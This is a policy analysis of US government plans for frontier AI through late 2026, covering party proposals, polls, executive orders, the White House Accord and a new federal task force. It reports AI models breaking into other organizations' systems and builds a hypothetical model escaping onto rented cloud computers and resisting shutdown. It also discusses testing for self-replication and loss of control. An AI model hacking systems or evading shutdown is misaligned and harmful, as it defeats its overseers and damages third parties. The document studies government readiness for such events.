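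James Talarico, the senator-elect from Texas, has proposed tightening export controls on advanced chips and training workers whom AI may displace. The training at least addresses job loss, a danger Buchanan said the Biden White House had done little about beyond an intellectual exercise. But it would help only if there were other jobs to train people for, and the more alarming forecasts are that there won't be.

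The Axios complaint needs revising, because several Democrats do have proposals. But the party has not chosen among them, and they do not form a single plan. Proposals for independent testing assume that companies will keep building more capable models, while Ansari wants them to stop. Lofgren, who hopes to lead the House Science Committee, promises "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", which nearly everyone in the party could accept. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on the core ideas for a law, and senators had not decided whether to create a new committee on AI.

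### Trump and the Republicans

Axios thought voters knew roughly what to expect from Republicans, who would mostly leave AI companies alone and try to beat China. Trump has been consistent about this. McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* includes a recording of him telling technology executives in September, "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser." In November he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". His administration uses that name for AI in general, so the post does not show that he wants machines far more capable than people. He also offered to work with states that want to grow rich from AI, but did not explain how.

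Choosing not to regulate is a position, but Trump also encourages AI companies to police themselves, so it is reasonable to ask what he would do if they failed. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the voluntary accord the companies signed with him states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Yet his White House has assigned Jay Clayton to develop plans for AI-enabled threats, so the remark alone is weak evidence that he sees no need for a fallback. A leader's words can be a bad guide to what his staff are working on or what he will do next year. Sanders told McQue that Trump "changes his mind every day" and thought he might still be open to persuasion on safety.

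The administration's answers on jobs assume that any disruption will be temporary. A White House official told Reuters that the priority was a "booming economy", so that workers would have many opportunities and would suffer little from "any short-term disruptions". Vance's answer about bank tellers and cash machines assumed that work would adapt as it had before. They may be right, but neither answer includes anything the government would do if the disruption lasted.

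Some Republicans in Congress want more than this. The bipartisan House task force that Representative Jay Obernolte of California co-chaired in 2024 favored letting existing regulators handle AI, each in its own field. That gives officials clear jobs when AI goes wrong in a hospital or a bank, but it helps less with a general model that belongs to no particular industry. Representative Andrew Garbarino of New York told MeriTalk that network defenders must be able to use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Jace Yarbrough, newly elected in Texas, said the country must "win the new space race" with China, a statement that gives a goal but no way to reach it.

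Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has made the most specific proposals of any Republican. He introduced two bills with Democratic co-sponsors in autumn 2025, which Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes and opposes. One would treat AI systems as products, so that people harmed by them could sue the developer. The other would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval, and would fine them $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying.

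Dean Ball called the testing bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Seven months later, he and Buchanan proposed mandatory safety audits. These positions are compatible, because an auditor can report on a model without being able to block it. People who agree that frontier models should be examined independently can still disagree about whether the government should be able to block them, and the Democratic proposals leave much of that disagreement unsettled.

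### A permit freeze in Texas

In the race for governor of Texas, the argument about AI centered on data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, had said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found that some permits were still being issued, and the state had to shut down the automatic system responsible.

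Stopping the permits was a much simpler task than containing a model. Abbott had announced a definite action and had state officials to carry it out, but the permits continued. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat him, called his freeze a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. Either policy could slow the industry's growth in one large state, but neither covers what a governor should do about a dangerous model, which may be running in another state.

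### Eleven proposals compared

The table covers statements by leaders or their staff and news accounts of their bills. The text of the bills may answer some of the questions in the last column. Where nobody has specified a power, the table gives the one the proposal would need.

| Proposal | Who would carry it out | Under what power | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey: hold hearings on AI | Committee chairs | Congress's existing power to compel testimony | What the hearings should lead to |
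| Ansari: pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Not stated | A new statute | Which models the pause covers, and what would end it |
| Sanders: ban superintelligence permanently | Federal prosecutors, presumably | A new statute with prison terms | How to recognize a forbidden project before it succeeds |
| El-Sayed: create an AI regulator with powers like the FDA's | A new independent agency | A new statute | Whether companies would need approval before release |
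| Trahan: require independent testing | Independent experts | A new statute | Who writes the standards, and what follows if a model fails |
| Rutinel: require incident reports and reviews before release | Companies and independent reviewers | A new statute | Which office receives the reports and acts on them |
| Talarico: tighten export controls on chips | The Commerce Department | Existing export-control law | What to do about dangerous models built in America |
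| Hawley: require federal testing and approval | The Energy Department | A new statute with daily fines | What result would keep a model off the market |
| Hawley: make developers liable for harm | Courts, when injured people sue | A new statute | What happens if the damage exceeds what a company can pay |
| Trump: let companies police themselves | The companies, with outside auditors | A voluntary accord | What happens when a company does not comply |
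| Hinojosa: halt data center construction in Texas | The governor and state agencies | State permit powers, perhaps with a new law | What would end the moratorium |

Leaders could act on Markey's and Talarico's ideas under existing powers, though Trump would control the export rules until 2029. Neither idea would stop an American developer from releasing a dangerous model. The proposals that might do so need a new law, and so probably Trump's signature.

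Almost none of the eleven proposals names an event that would trigger action, as if-then commitments do. The bans and the construction halt would apply as soon as they took effect, and testing would follow developers' release schedules. Rutinel's incident reports come closest because an event would trigger them, but a report is only the first step. None of these leaders has publicly said what the government should do in the hours after it receives one.

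### Studies of legislators and officials

Selective quotation can make Congress look either alarmed or complacent. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* collects 14 worried statements by politicians. It is a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence. One politician calls AI the biggest technological threat since the atomic bomb, and another fears that the race to be first in AI is "the race to be the first to lose control". Only two of the 14 statements commit the speaker to a definite position. One speaker refuses to vote for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the other opposes releasing AI "until we know it's safe".

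Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that officials were beginning to recognize the danger, so the page is good evidence that some had, but not of how common the worry was. The page contains few proposals, but that is weak evidence that these politicians had none, because it quotes only a few sentences from each and leaves out any measures they may have backed elsewhere.

Research with a fixed method avoids some of these problems. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It classifies the witnesses, groups passages of one to six lines into themes, and looks for shared ideas about AI, especially those that came from the industry or from older visions of technological progress. The paper studies how senators and witnesses framed the problem. It does not count how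 many legislators expected AGI or had a policy for it, and six hearings on one subject would be a poor sample for that. The hearings also took place at least a year and a half before the hacking of July 2026.

Surveys of officials have concentrated on local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares answers from 2022 and 2023. It identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, Horowitz and Khan's survey of 690 local officials. That survey asked about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, and approval varied widely by use. City and county officials may have to cope with some effects of advanced AI, but they do not control export rules or negotiate with frontier developers. Their 2023 answers are weak evidence of what members of Congress, or even the same local officials, thought three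 years later.

### What voters want

Polls can measure how much the public wants leaders to act but not how good a plan is, since few respondents will have read one.

On October 7, 2026, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos published an online survey of 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, with a margin of error of two points. Reuters reported that 57 percent of registered voters said the Trump administration "has not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all". A third of Republicans agreed, and 54 percent of voters thought the same of Congress. Eighty percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. About 84 percent saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60 percent for illegal immigration.

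Answers to questions about catastrophe depend heavily on wording. In the same poll, 62 percent said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, about as many as in August 2025. Also in October, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll asked people to rate particular risks, and 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction, The Pulse of NH reports. Someone can think a disaster is possible without rating the risk as high. By comparison, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which had already happened.

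Most people also say they would accept slower progress. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 73 percent said developing AI safely and responsibly mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 percent said the opposite. Most respondents therefore rejected Trump's main argument, at least when a pollster presented the two aims as alternatives.

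Voters agree much less about who should be in charge. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 28 percent chose the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Opinion may have changed since then, because most respondents in the September 2026 poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

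In the NBC News exit poll in November, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, and 76 percent said they would oppose a new one in their community, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. MeriTalk describes the same poll as covering AI and data centers together, and reports that 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans put the subject in one of the top two categories. The difference matters because a voter angry about electricity bills and noise may have no view on whether the government should test frontier models.

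Other results suggest that even data centers were seldom the deciding issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that only 3 percent of voters in NBC's October poll named them as the country's most important problem. The article still argues that they mattered, because their opponents won 39 of 41 local ballot measures and because anger about them fed a wider anger about prices. Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, possibly because Republican candidates had turned against data centers too. Candidates have a clear incentive to promise limits on buildings that voters can see, and much less reason to spend a campaign explaining who would shut down a runaway model.

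## Federal strategy documents from 2023 to mid-2026

Executive orders, memoranda and strategies are better evidence of a plan than speeches because they assign specific tasks to specific officials. Biden and Trump issued several on advanced AI between October 2023 and June 2026. The texts show a good deal about what would trigger action, who would be responsible and under what legal authority, but less about funding and whether the plan would last. They don't show whether agencies followed the instructions, which depends largely on the agencies' staff and budgets.

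### Biden's executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30. Its most concrete part required developers to report to the Commerce Department on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could pose a serious risk to security. Biden gave three examples of what such a model might do: make it much easier for a non-expert to build a chemical or biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

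It is hard to know before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Secretary chose a better rule, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. The thresholds for general models and for clusters are related:

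10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

The smallest cluster that must be reported would therefore need 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed to train the smallest model that must be reported, and longer in practice.

Computing power is a convenient trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. This matters because the duty applied even to companies that only intended to build such a model. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing, so a fixed threshold fails to cover some models it should. Biden let the Commerce Secretary update the threshold, which partly solves this problem.

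Developers had to describe how they protected the training process from attack and who held the model's trained parameters. They also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the government issued its own guidance, these had to include the results of any tests of whether the model could copy itself. In the case of the model on rented computers, officials might therefore have known beforehand that it could escape. But developers did not have to report an actual escape, the results came from their own testing, and Biden did not tell the Commerce Department what to do if the results were alarming.

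The reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing national defense supplies, so the order referred to ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Biden used the act to demand information but did not claim that it allowed him to stop a model's release.

For cloud companies he used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for hacking. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to check their foreign customers' identities and keep records of their addresses and means of payment. Such records could help an investigator looking for an escaped model. But the regulations would have covered only foreign customers, and companies would have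 had to report only training, not the computing an escaped model needs to run.

The order's instructions vary widely in precision. Owners of large clusters had to report "the existence and location of these clusters", which is specific enough for a company lawyer to know how to comply. Agencies overseeing power, water and other critical infrastructure had to assess how AI might make it more vulnerable, and "consider ways to mitigate these vulnerabilities". An agency could do that quickly without changing anything. On open-weight models, the Commerce Department had to consult the public and send the president recommendations. Whether to restrict those models was still undecided when Buchanan spoke to Klein 17 months after the order.

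### The memorandum of October 2024

The order also required Biden's advisers to draft a memorandum on AI and national security, which he signed on October 24, 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with developers for voluntary tests of frontier models, before and after release. The tests would cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and "system autonomy", or how far a model can act without human direction. Of these, system autonomy is the closest to loss of control. The Energy Department would test for nuclear risks.

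One easily checked instruction required the institute to pursue, within 180 days, voluntary testing of "at least two frontier AI models" before their public release, FedScoop reported. The institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so this was within reach. But the testing was "subject to private sector cooperation", according to the law firm Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security and Trustworthiness*, so a developer worried about the results could refuse.

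Another instruction required intelligence officials and several departments to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain. That was a good start, but they then had to "take all steps, as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", to reduce the risk. This wording was too vague for anyone to tell afterwards which steps an agency had missed.

The memorandum's worst problem was its timing. Its 180-day deadlines fell on April 22, 2025 (Alston & Bird, *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*), three months after Biden left office. Even the 90-day deadlines, including one for a review of intelligence priorities, fell two days after Trump's inauguration. A Democratic successor would probably have kept the memorandum, so signing it was not pointless, but the work depended on who won the election. The public text omits some of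 what Biden ordered, because a classified annex deals with adversaries' use of AI.

### What Trump revoked

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to a note to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The order had lasted less than 15 months, and its instruction to collect reports from developers ended with it. The Defense Production Act remained law, however, and a president could issue a similar instruction again.

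Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179. The order directed his advisers to write a new action plan and to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The memorandum was a separate document, so revoking Biden's order did not automatically cancel it. But the review covered the memorandum because its opening states that it fulfills a section of Biden's order.

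The voluntary part of Biden's system outlasted the compulsory part. The AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, CAISI, as did the idea that the government should test frontier models by agreement with their developers. This may be because an office with staff and working relationships is harder to abolish than a reporting rule, or because the new administration found the office useful.

### America's AI Action Plan

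The White House published its new plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. The plan describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and is meant to help the United States win it. It has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, each made up of "recommended policy actions". Most of the measures on severe risks are in a few short passages, but the measures usually name the agencies involved.

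| Task | Who leads | What the plan recommends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating frontier models | CAISI, with agencies that have expertise in weapons and hacking | Test for national security risks in partnership with developers, and recruit leading researchers | What happens if a model does badly |
| Responding to incidents | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including CAISI, for standards; Homeland Security for sharing information on threats | Add AI to existing response playbooks, equip response teams and create an information-sharing center | Who takes charge if a private company loses control of a model |
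| Biosecurity | The White House science office for data-sharing; nobody named for enforcement | Screen orders for synthetic DNA and the customers placing them | Buyers who receive no federal money |
| Interpretability and control | The Pentagon's research agency DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | Start a research program on how models work and how to control them | How large the program should be, and when it should produce results |
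| Job losses | The Labor Department, with help from the government's statistical agencies | Study the effects, plan for several scenarios and pilot rapid retraining | What level of job loss would require a larger response |

The biosecurity passage in Trump's plan is stricter than Biden's order, which Republicans had criticized as heavy-handed. Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy the genetic material of a dangerous germ. Under Biden's order, agencies that fund life-science research would require the scientists they supported to buy from companies that screened orders, and a company could show that it did so "through an attestation". Trump's plan calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

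The incident-response passage mostly adapts procedures for cyberattacks. After an attack, federal agencies follow a playbook kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the plan would have the agencies' security chiefs consult AI officials, including those at CAISI. This would help if an AI system failed inside a federal agency or a power company, but it would help less if a model escaped from its developer, because the plan assigns no one to lead the response across companies.

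The plan also recommends that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies giving it priority access to computers in a national emergency. The agreements are meant to let the military use more AI during a conflict, but officials trying to shut down a runaway model would need to reach the same companies. Adding an emergency shutdown procedure to the agreements would probably take little extra work.

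The plan promises in its introduction that AI will help Americans by "complementing their work—not replacing it", but it also recommends retraining people who lose their jobs to AI. Its research office would study a range of outcomes, which is more than Buchanan said the Biden White House had done. The retraining would rely on existing laws and available discretionary funding, so it might help a few thousand displaced workers in a pilot program but could hardly cope with mass unemployment.

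### What the plan leaves out

The plan does not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. Its passage on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) comes closest. The passage says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behavior hard to predict. The concern it raises is that the military may be unable to rely on such systems.

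CAISI could test whether models can copy themselves without calling this loss of control. The introduction includes a promise to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks", and DARPA's program would include research on controlling AI systems. But Biden's documents listed self-replication and autonomy among the things to test, and Trump's list of national security risks, which runs from cyberattacks and weapons to "novel security vulnerabilities", includes neither. A CAISI official who wanted to spend scarce staff time testing whether models could escape human control would have had clearer instructions in 2024 than in 2025.

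The plan passes the owner test more often than the others. It has almost no deadlines and no budget. One of its few measurable instructions is for CAISI to hold meetings on evaluation "at least twice per year". Three departments and agencies must "encourage the responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information", which they could do with very little effort. GAO had found a similar imbalance in the counterterrorism strategies. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on the day of publication that the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency actions that followed. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), he nevertheless welcomed its promise to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

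Defenders have a good case that this is a plan, though critics may not share its goal of keeping the United States ahead in AI. Many of its proposals are specific. It identifies the environmental laws that slow data center construction and proposes exemptions from particular reviews. It also proposes export controls on components of chip-making machines, which existing controls had often missed. Defenders can add, as the plan does in its section on evaluations, that leading in AI is itself a safety measure, because American officials who see the most capable models first can learn what adversaries will soon be able to do.

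Several outside experts concerned about AI's risks were also fairly pleased with the plan. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) praised its measures on incident response and secure military systems. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* approved of its emphasis on evaluating frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) liked the preparations for AI failures but worried more that the administration would politicize funding by withholding it from states whose AI rules it disliked. These were first reactions, before anyone knew what agencies would do with the plan, but they are some evidence that it was not only about growth.

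Critics argue that the plan prepares for growth and leaves out the hardest cases, and the text gives them considerable support. The plan identifies which permits stand in the way of data centers, but it proposes no response to a frontier model that fails its tests, not even contacting the developer. Still, the rule on synthetic DNA is among the firmest in the document, and parts of the electricity section are vague, including a call for "a strategic blueprint for navigating the complex energy landscape". Overall, the plan explains much more about how the government would build computing capacity than about how it would turn some of it off.

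### The order against state laws

Trump's next major documents dealt mainly with the states. Executive Order 14365, which he signed in December 2025, gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and tied some federal broadband money to the results. Its broader aim was a "minimally burdensome" national policy, but officials can infer very little from that phrase about which burdens are acceptable.

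In one provision that might have affected frontier developers directly, Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard for what developers must report and disclose about their models, which would override conflicting state rules. This could have replaced some of the information lost when he revoked Biden's order. But the commission regulates telephone, broadcasting and similar services, and its authority over AI developers is doubtful.

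The order also directed two White House advisers to prepare legislation, and the administration published its framework on March 20, 2026. The framework recommended that Congress override many state AI laws and advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. It gave agencies nothing to carry out, and its recommendations would take effect only if Congress enacted them. Lawmakers had already failed to agree on overriding state laws.

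By the tests used here, the December order is quite a good plan for dealing with state legislatures, because it puts someone in charge, sets a deadline and provides lawyers who can go to court. But it does not prepare the federal government to take over the work those rules did if a state's safety rules are struck down.

### Voluntary reviews of frontier models

In spring 2026, the White House considered something closer to Biden's approach. An early draft of a new order would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump then called off a White House signing ceremony because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Less than two weeks later, on June 2, he signed a voluntary version, Executive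 Order 14409.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a review of AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects military networks, helps develop classified tests of how well models can hack. Its director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model they are building qualifies and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days. The government and the developer can then choose trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to use the model early and repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to design the review.

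The order places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", though news reports described them as coming before public release, which may be later. The difference matters because a capable model can leak or cause damage even when only a few dozen companies have it.

The order resembles an if-then commitment without the "then". The "if" is better than Biden's computing threshold because it is based on what a model can do. The order also makes the Director of NSA responsible for determining whether a model meets it. But when a model crosses the threshold, its developer does not have to do anything. Trump expressly ruled out reading this part of the order as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company could learn that its model was dangerous and release it the next day. The public could not check the threshold because the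 tests are classified.

Other instructions in the order are less clear. The Secretary of War, Trump's title for the Secretary of Defense, must protect military computers by "taking appropriate and expeditious action consistent with the purpose of this order". The White House budget office must check whether existing grants can fund AI tools that find software flaws. The government's personnel office must expand a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists. All of it is "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard phrase in executive orders.

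The threshold covers only hacking. A model that could help design a germ but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, nor would one whose main danger was that it resisted being switched off. Concentrating on hacking was reasonable in June 2026, because the danger was immediate and the NSA knew the subject well. CAISI could still examine other risks under its own agreements. But the White House had by now assigned overlapping work to different agencies, which could have left a developer unsure whom to tell about an alarming test result. In 2024 Biden had made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers, and in 2025 Trump's plan had CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models. The June order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the review. They were to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the order did not mention CAISI.

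Another section told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so the instruction is sensible for criminals who use AI as a tool but much harder to apply when an AI agent breaks in without being told to. This became a practical problem within six weeks.

The June order would have given some help to officials facing the model on rented computers. If the developer had volunteered the model for review, the NSA might already have known how well it could hack. A new clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, might have repaired some of the software flaws the model would try to use. But the developer had no obligation to submit the model, and might not yet have done so because the model had not been released. Neither Trump's order nor the earlier documents say which official should call the cloud company,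 or what that official could do if the company refused to switch the computers off.

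## The White House Accord, the Super Intelligence Force and talks with China

In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration took up some questions that its earlier documents had left open. On September 29, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. He had also just agreed with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, that their governments would warn each other of AI incidents. Together these are the administration's most direct attempt at a plan for frontier models that go wrong. All three are new, and several of their deadlines fall after early December 2026, so they still consist mostly of promises.

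### What the companies signed

The accord is one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Every company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four "layers of controls and audits":

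1. Internal controls, which monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team, which checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, which assesses whether the controls work.
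4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to take the steps whether or not a law required them.

The first layer promises both to monitor models and to ensure that they never hack anything by accident. Any company with enough money can do the monitoring, but the second promise is much harder to keep, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that developers don't yet know how. Under a literal reading, a company would break the accord the first time one of its agents got into a stranger's server, however careful the company had been. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this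 wording with incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed, so the signatories may have meant the second promise as a goal.

The other three layers concern procedure. A company could have the team, the auditor and the committee, find that all its controls were working as designed, and still release a model that helps people make weapons. Unlike if-then commitments, the accord has no threshold at which a company must delay a release. It also sets no standard for how good the controls must be.

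Several important companies did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, among those who attended the White House meeting without signing. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from AI developers in July 2023. They are also two of the three biggest cloud companies, and only the third, Google, signed the accord. In the case of the model on rented computers, the company that needs to switch the machines off may well be one that did not sign.

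### Who would know if a company broke its word

The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board. Suppose the auditor finds that the company's monitoring can't detect an agent using stolen passwords. The committee should have this fixed, but if it decides to wait until after a profitable release, the accord gives the auditor no one else to report to.

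Much also depends on how independent the committee is. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who obstruct him.

The four layers closely resemble the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee. Jay Clayton, who chairs the new task force, is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and he has pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk, Hindustan Times reports. In finance, however, the law backs these checks. Enron had an outside auditor and an audit committee, but it still committed accounting fraud. After that fraud and another at WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public body to inspect auditors and made it a crime for a chief executive to knowingly certify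 false accounts.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino. Breaking it may still carry an indirect legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might be in trouble, but one that openly dropped the audits would be much safer.

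### The Super Intelligence Force

When he presented the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not explain how it would work. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair, Jay Clayton, oversees the country's spy agencies as director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President Vance and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

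The four leaders are senior and have direct access to the president, which matters when agencies disagree about who should act. Kupor could also help recruit specialists. But none of the four comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI tests advanced models, or from the Treasury, which leads the talks with China and helped design the voluntary reviews that Trump ordered in June. Clayton also has another demanding job.

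In an announcement quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, Trump gave the task force the job of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It would also manage the government's dealings with consumers, religious organizations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies.

The White House has released few details, but news organizations have reported on the charter. Hindustan Times writes that the task force will examine the risks AI poses to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biosecurity. It will work with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FTC to recommend ways to improve the federal response to new threats. It has 120 days to report to Trump, and the report will also cover civil liberties,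 standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation.

The 120 days end on February 1, 2027, if counted from Trump's announcement, or about ten days later if counted from the task force's first meeting, in the week of October 12, when it adopted its charter. Either way, the report will arrive after Democrats have taken control of both houses of Congress, so any recommendation that requires a new law will need their votes.

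The task force will consider whether the law should require AI developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass the safeguards in their systems. This question matters more than most others in its charter because, in the case of the model on rented computers, such a law could produce the first report. The law would need careful drafting, since users try to bypass chatbots' safeguards all the time, and an office that received a report of every attempt would learn very little. For now, the task force is only studying the question.

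Clayton told CNBC that the first meeting had "set out a protocol and path" for making sure companies implement the accord. RedState (2026), a conservative news site, reports that the task force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to study three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning uses of AI that can help or harm; and "model control and accountability". The last subject is something of a change from Trump's AI Action Plan, which did not mention loss of control.

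Clayton is also the first official a developer could plausibly contact about any kind of AI emergency, which partly satisfies the owner test. But his role is to coordinate agencies, not command them, and the published accounts of the charter describe no budget and no power to inspect a company or give it an order. If an AI model escaped today, Clayton could ask the cloud company for help. If the company refused, he would have to find another agency with its own legal powers.

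### The deadlines for December and January

On December 3, members of the task force met the companies that had signed the accord and set dates for some of its terms. Nvidia took part even though Huang had resigned in November, which suggests that the companies see the promises as their own and not just those of the people who signed. Musk's SpaceX attended in place of xAI. CNA (2026) quotes the White House's statement on what they agreed.

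| Deadline | What each company is to do | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The companies "agreed" to do it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting in place controls on how models behave in critical areas | The companies agreed to announce the process, with no date for completing it |
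| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls | The companies "committed" to do it |
| January 31, 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | The companies "will aim" to do it |

The dates improve on the accord, which had none, by making it possible to say in January that a particular company is late. The promise about the board committee is the weakest, because a company whose committee has not met by the end of January can say that it tried. This is a little surprising, since arranging a meeting of directors is surely easier than controlling what a model does.

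The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, though the auditors would presumably apply those standards. An auditor could spend that month helping to write the standards, but would then be judging its own work. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so at their first meetings they may confirm little more than that the team and the auditor exist. The statement also leaves unclear whether all six companies will share one minimum standard or each will write its own.

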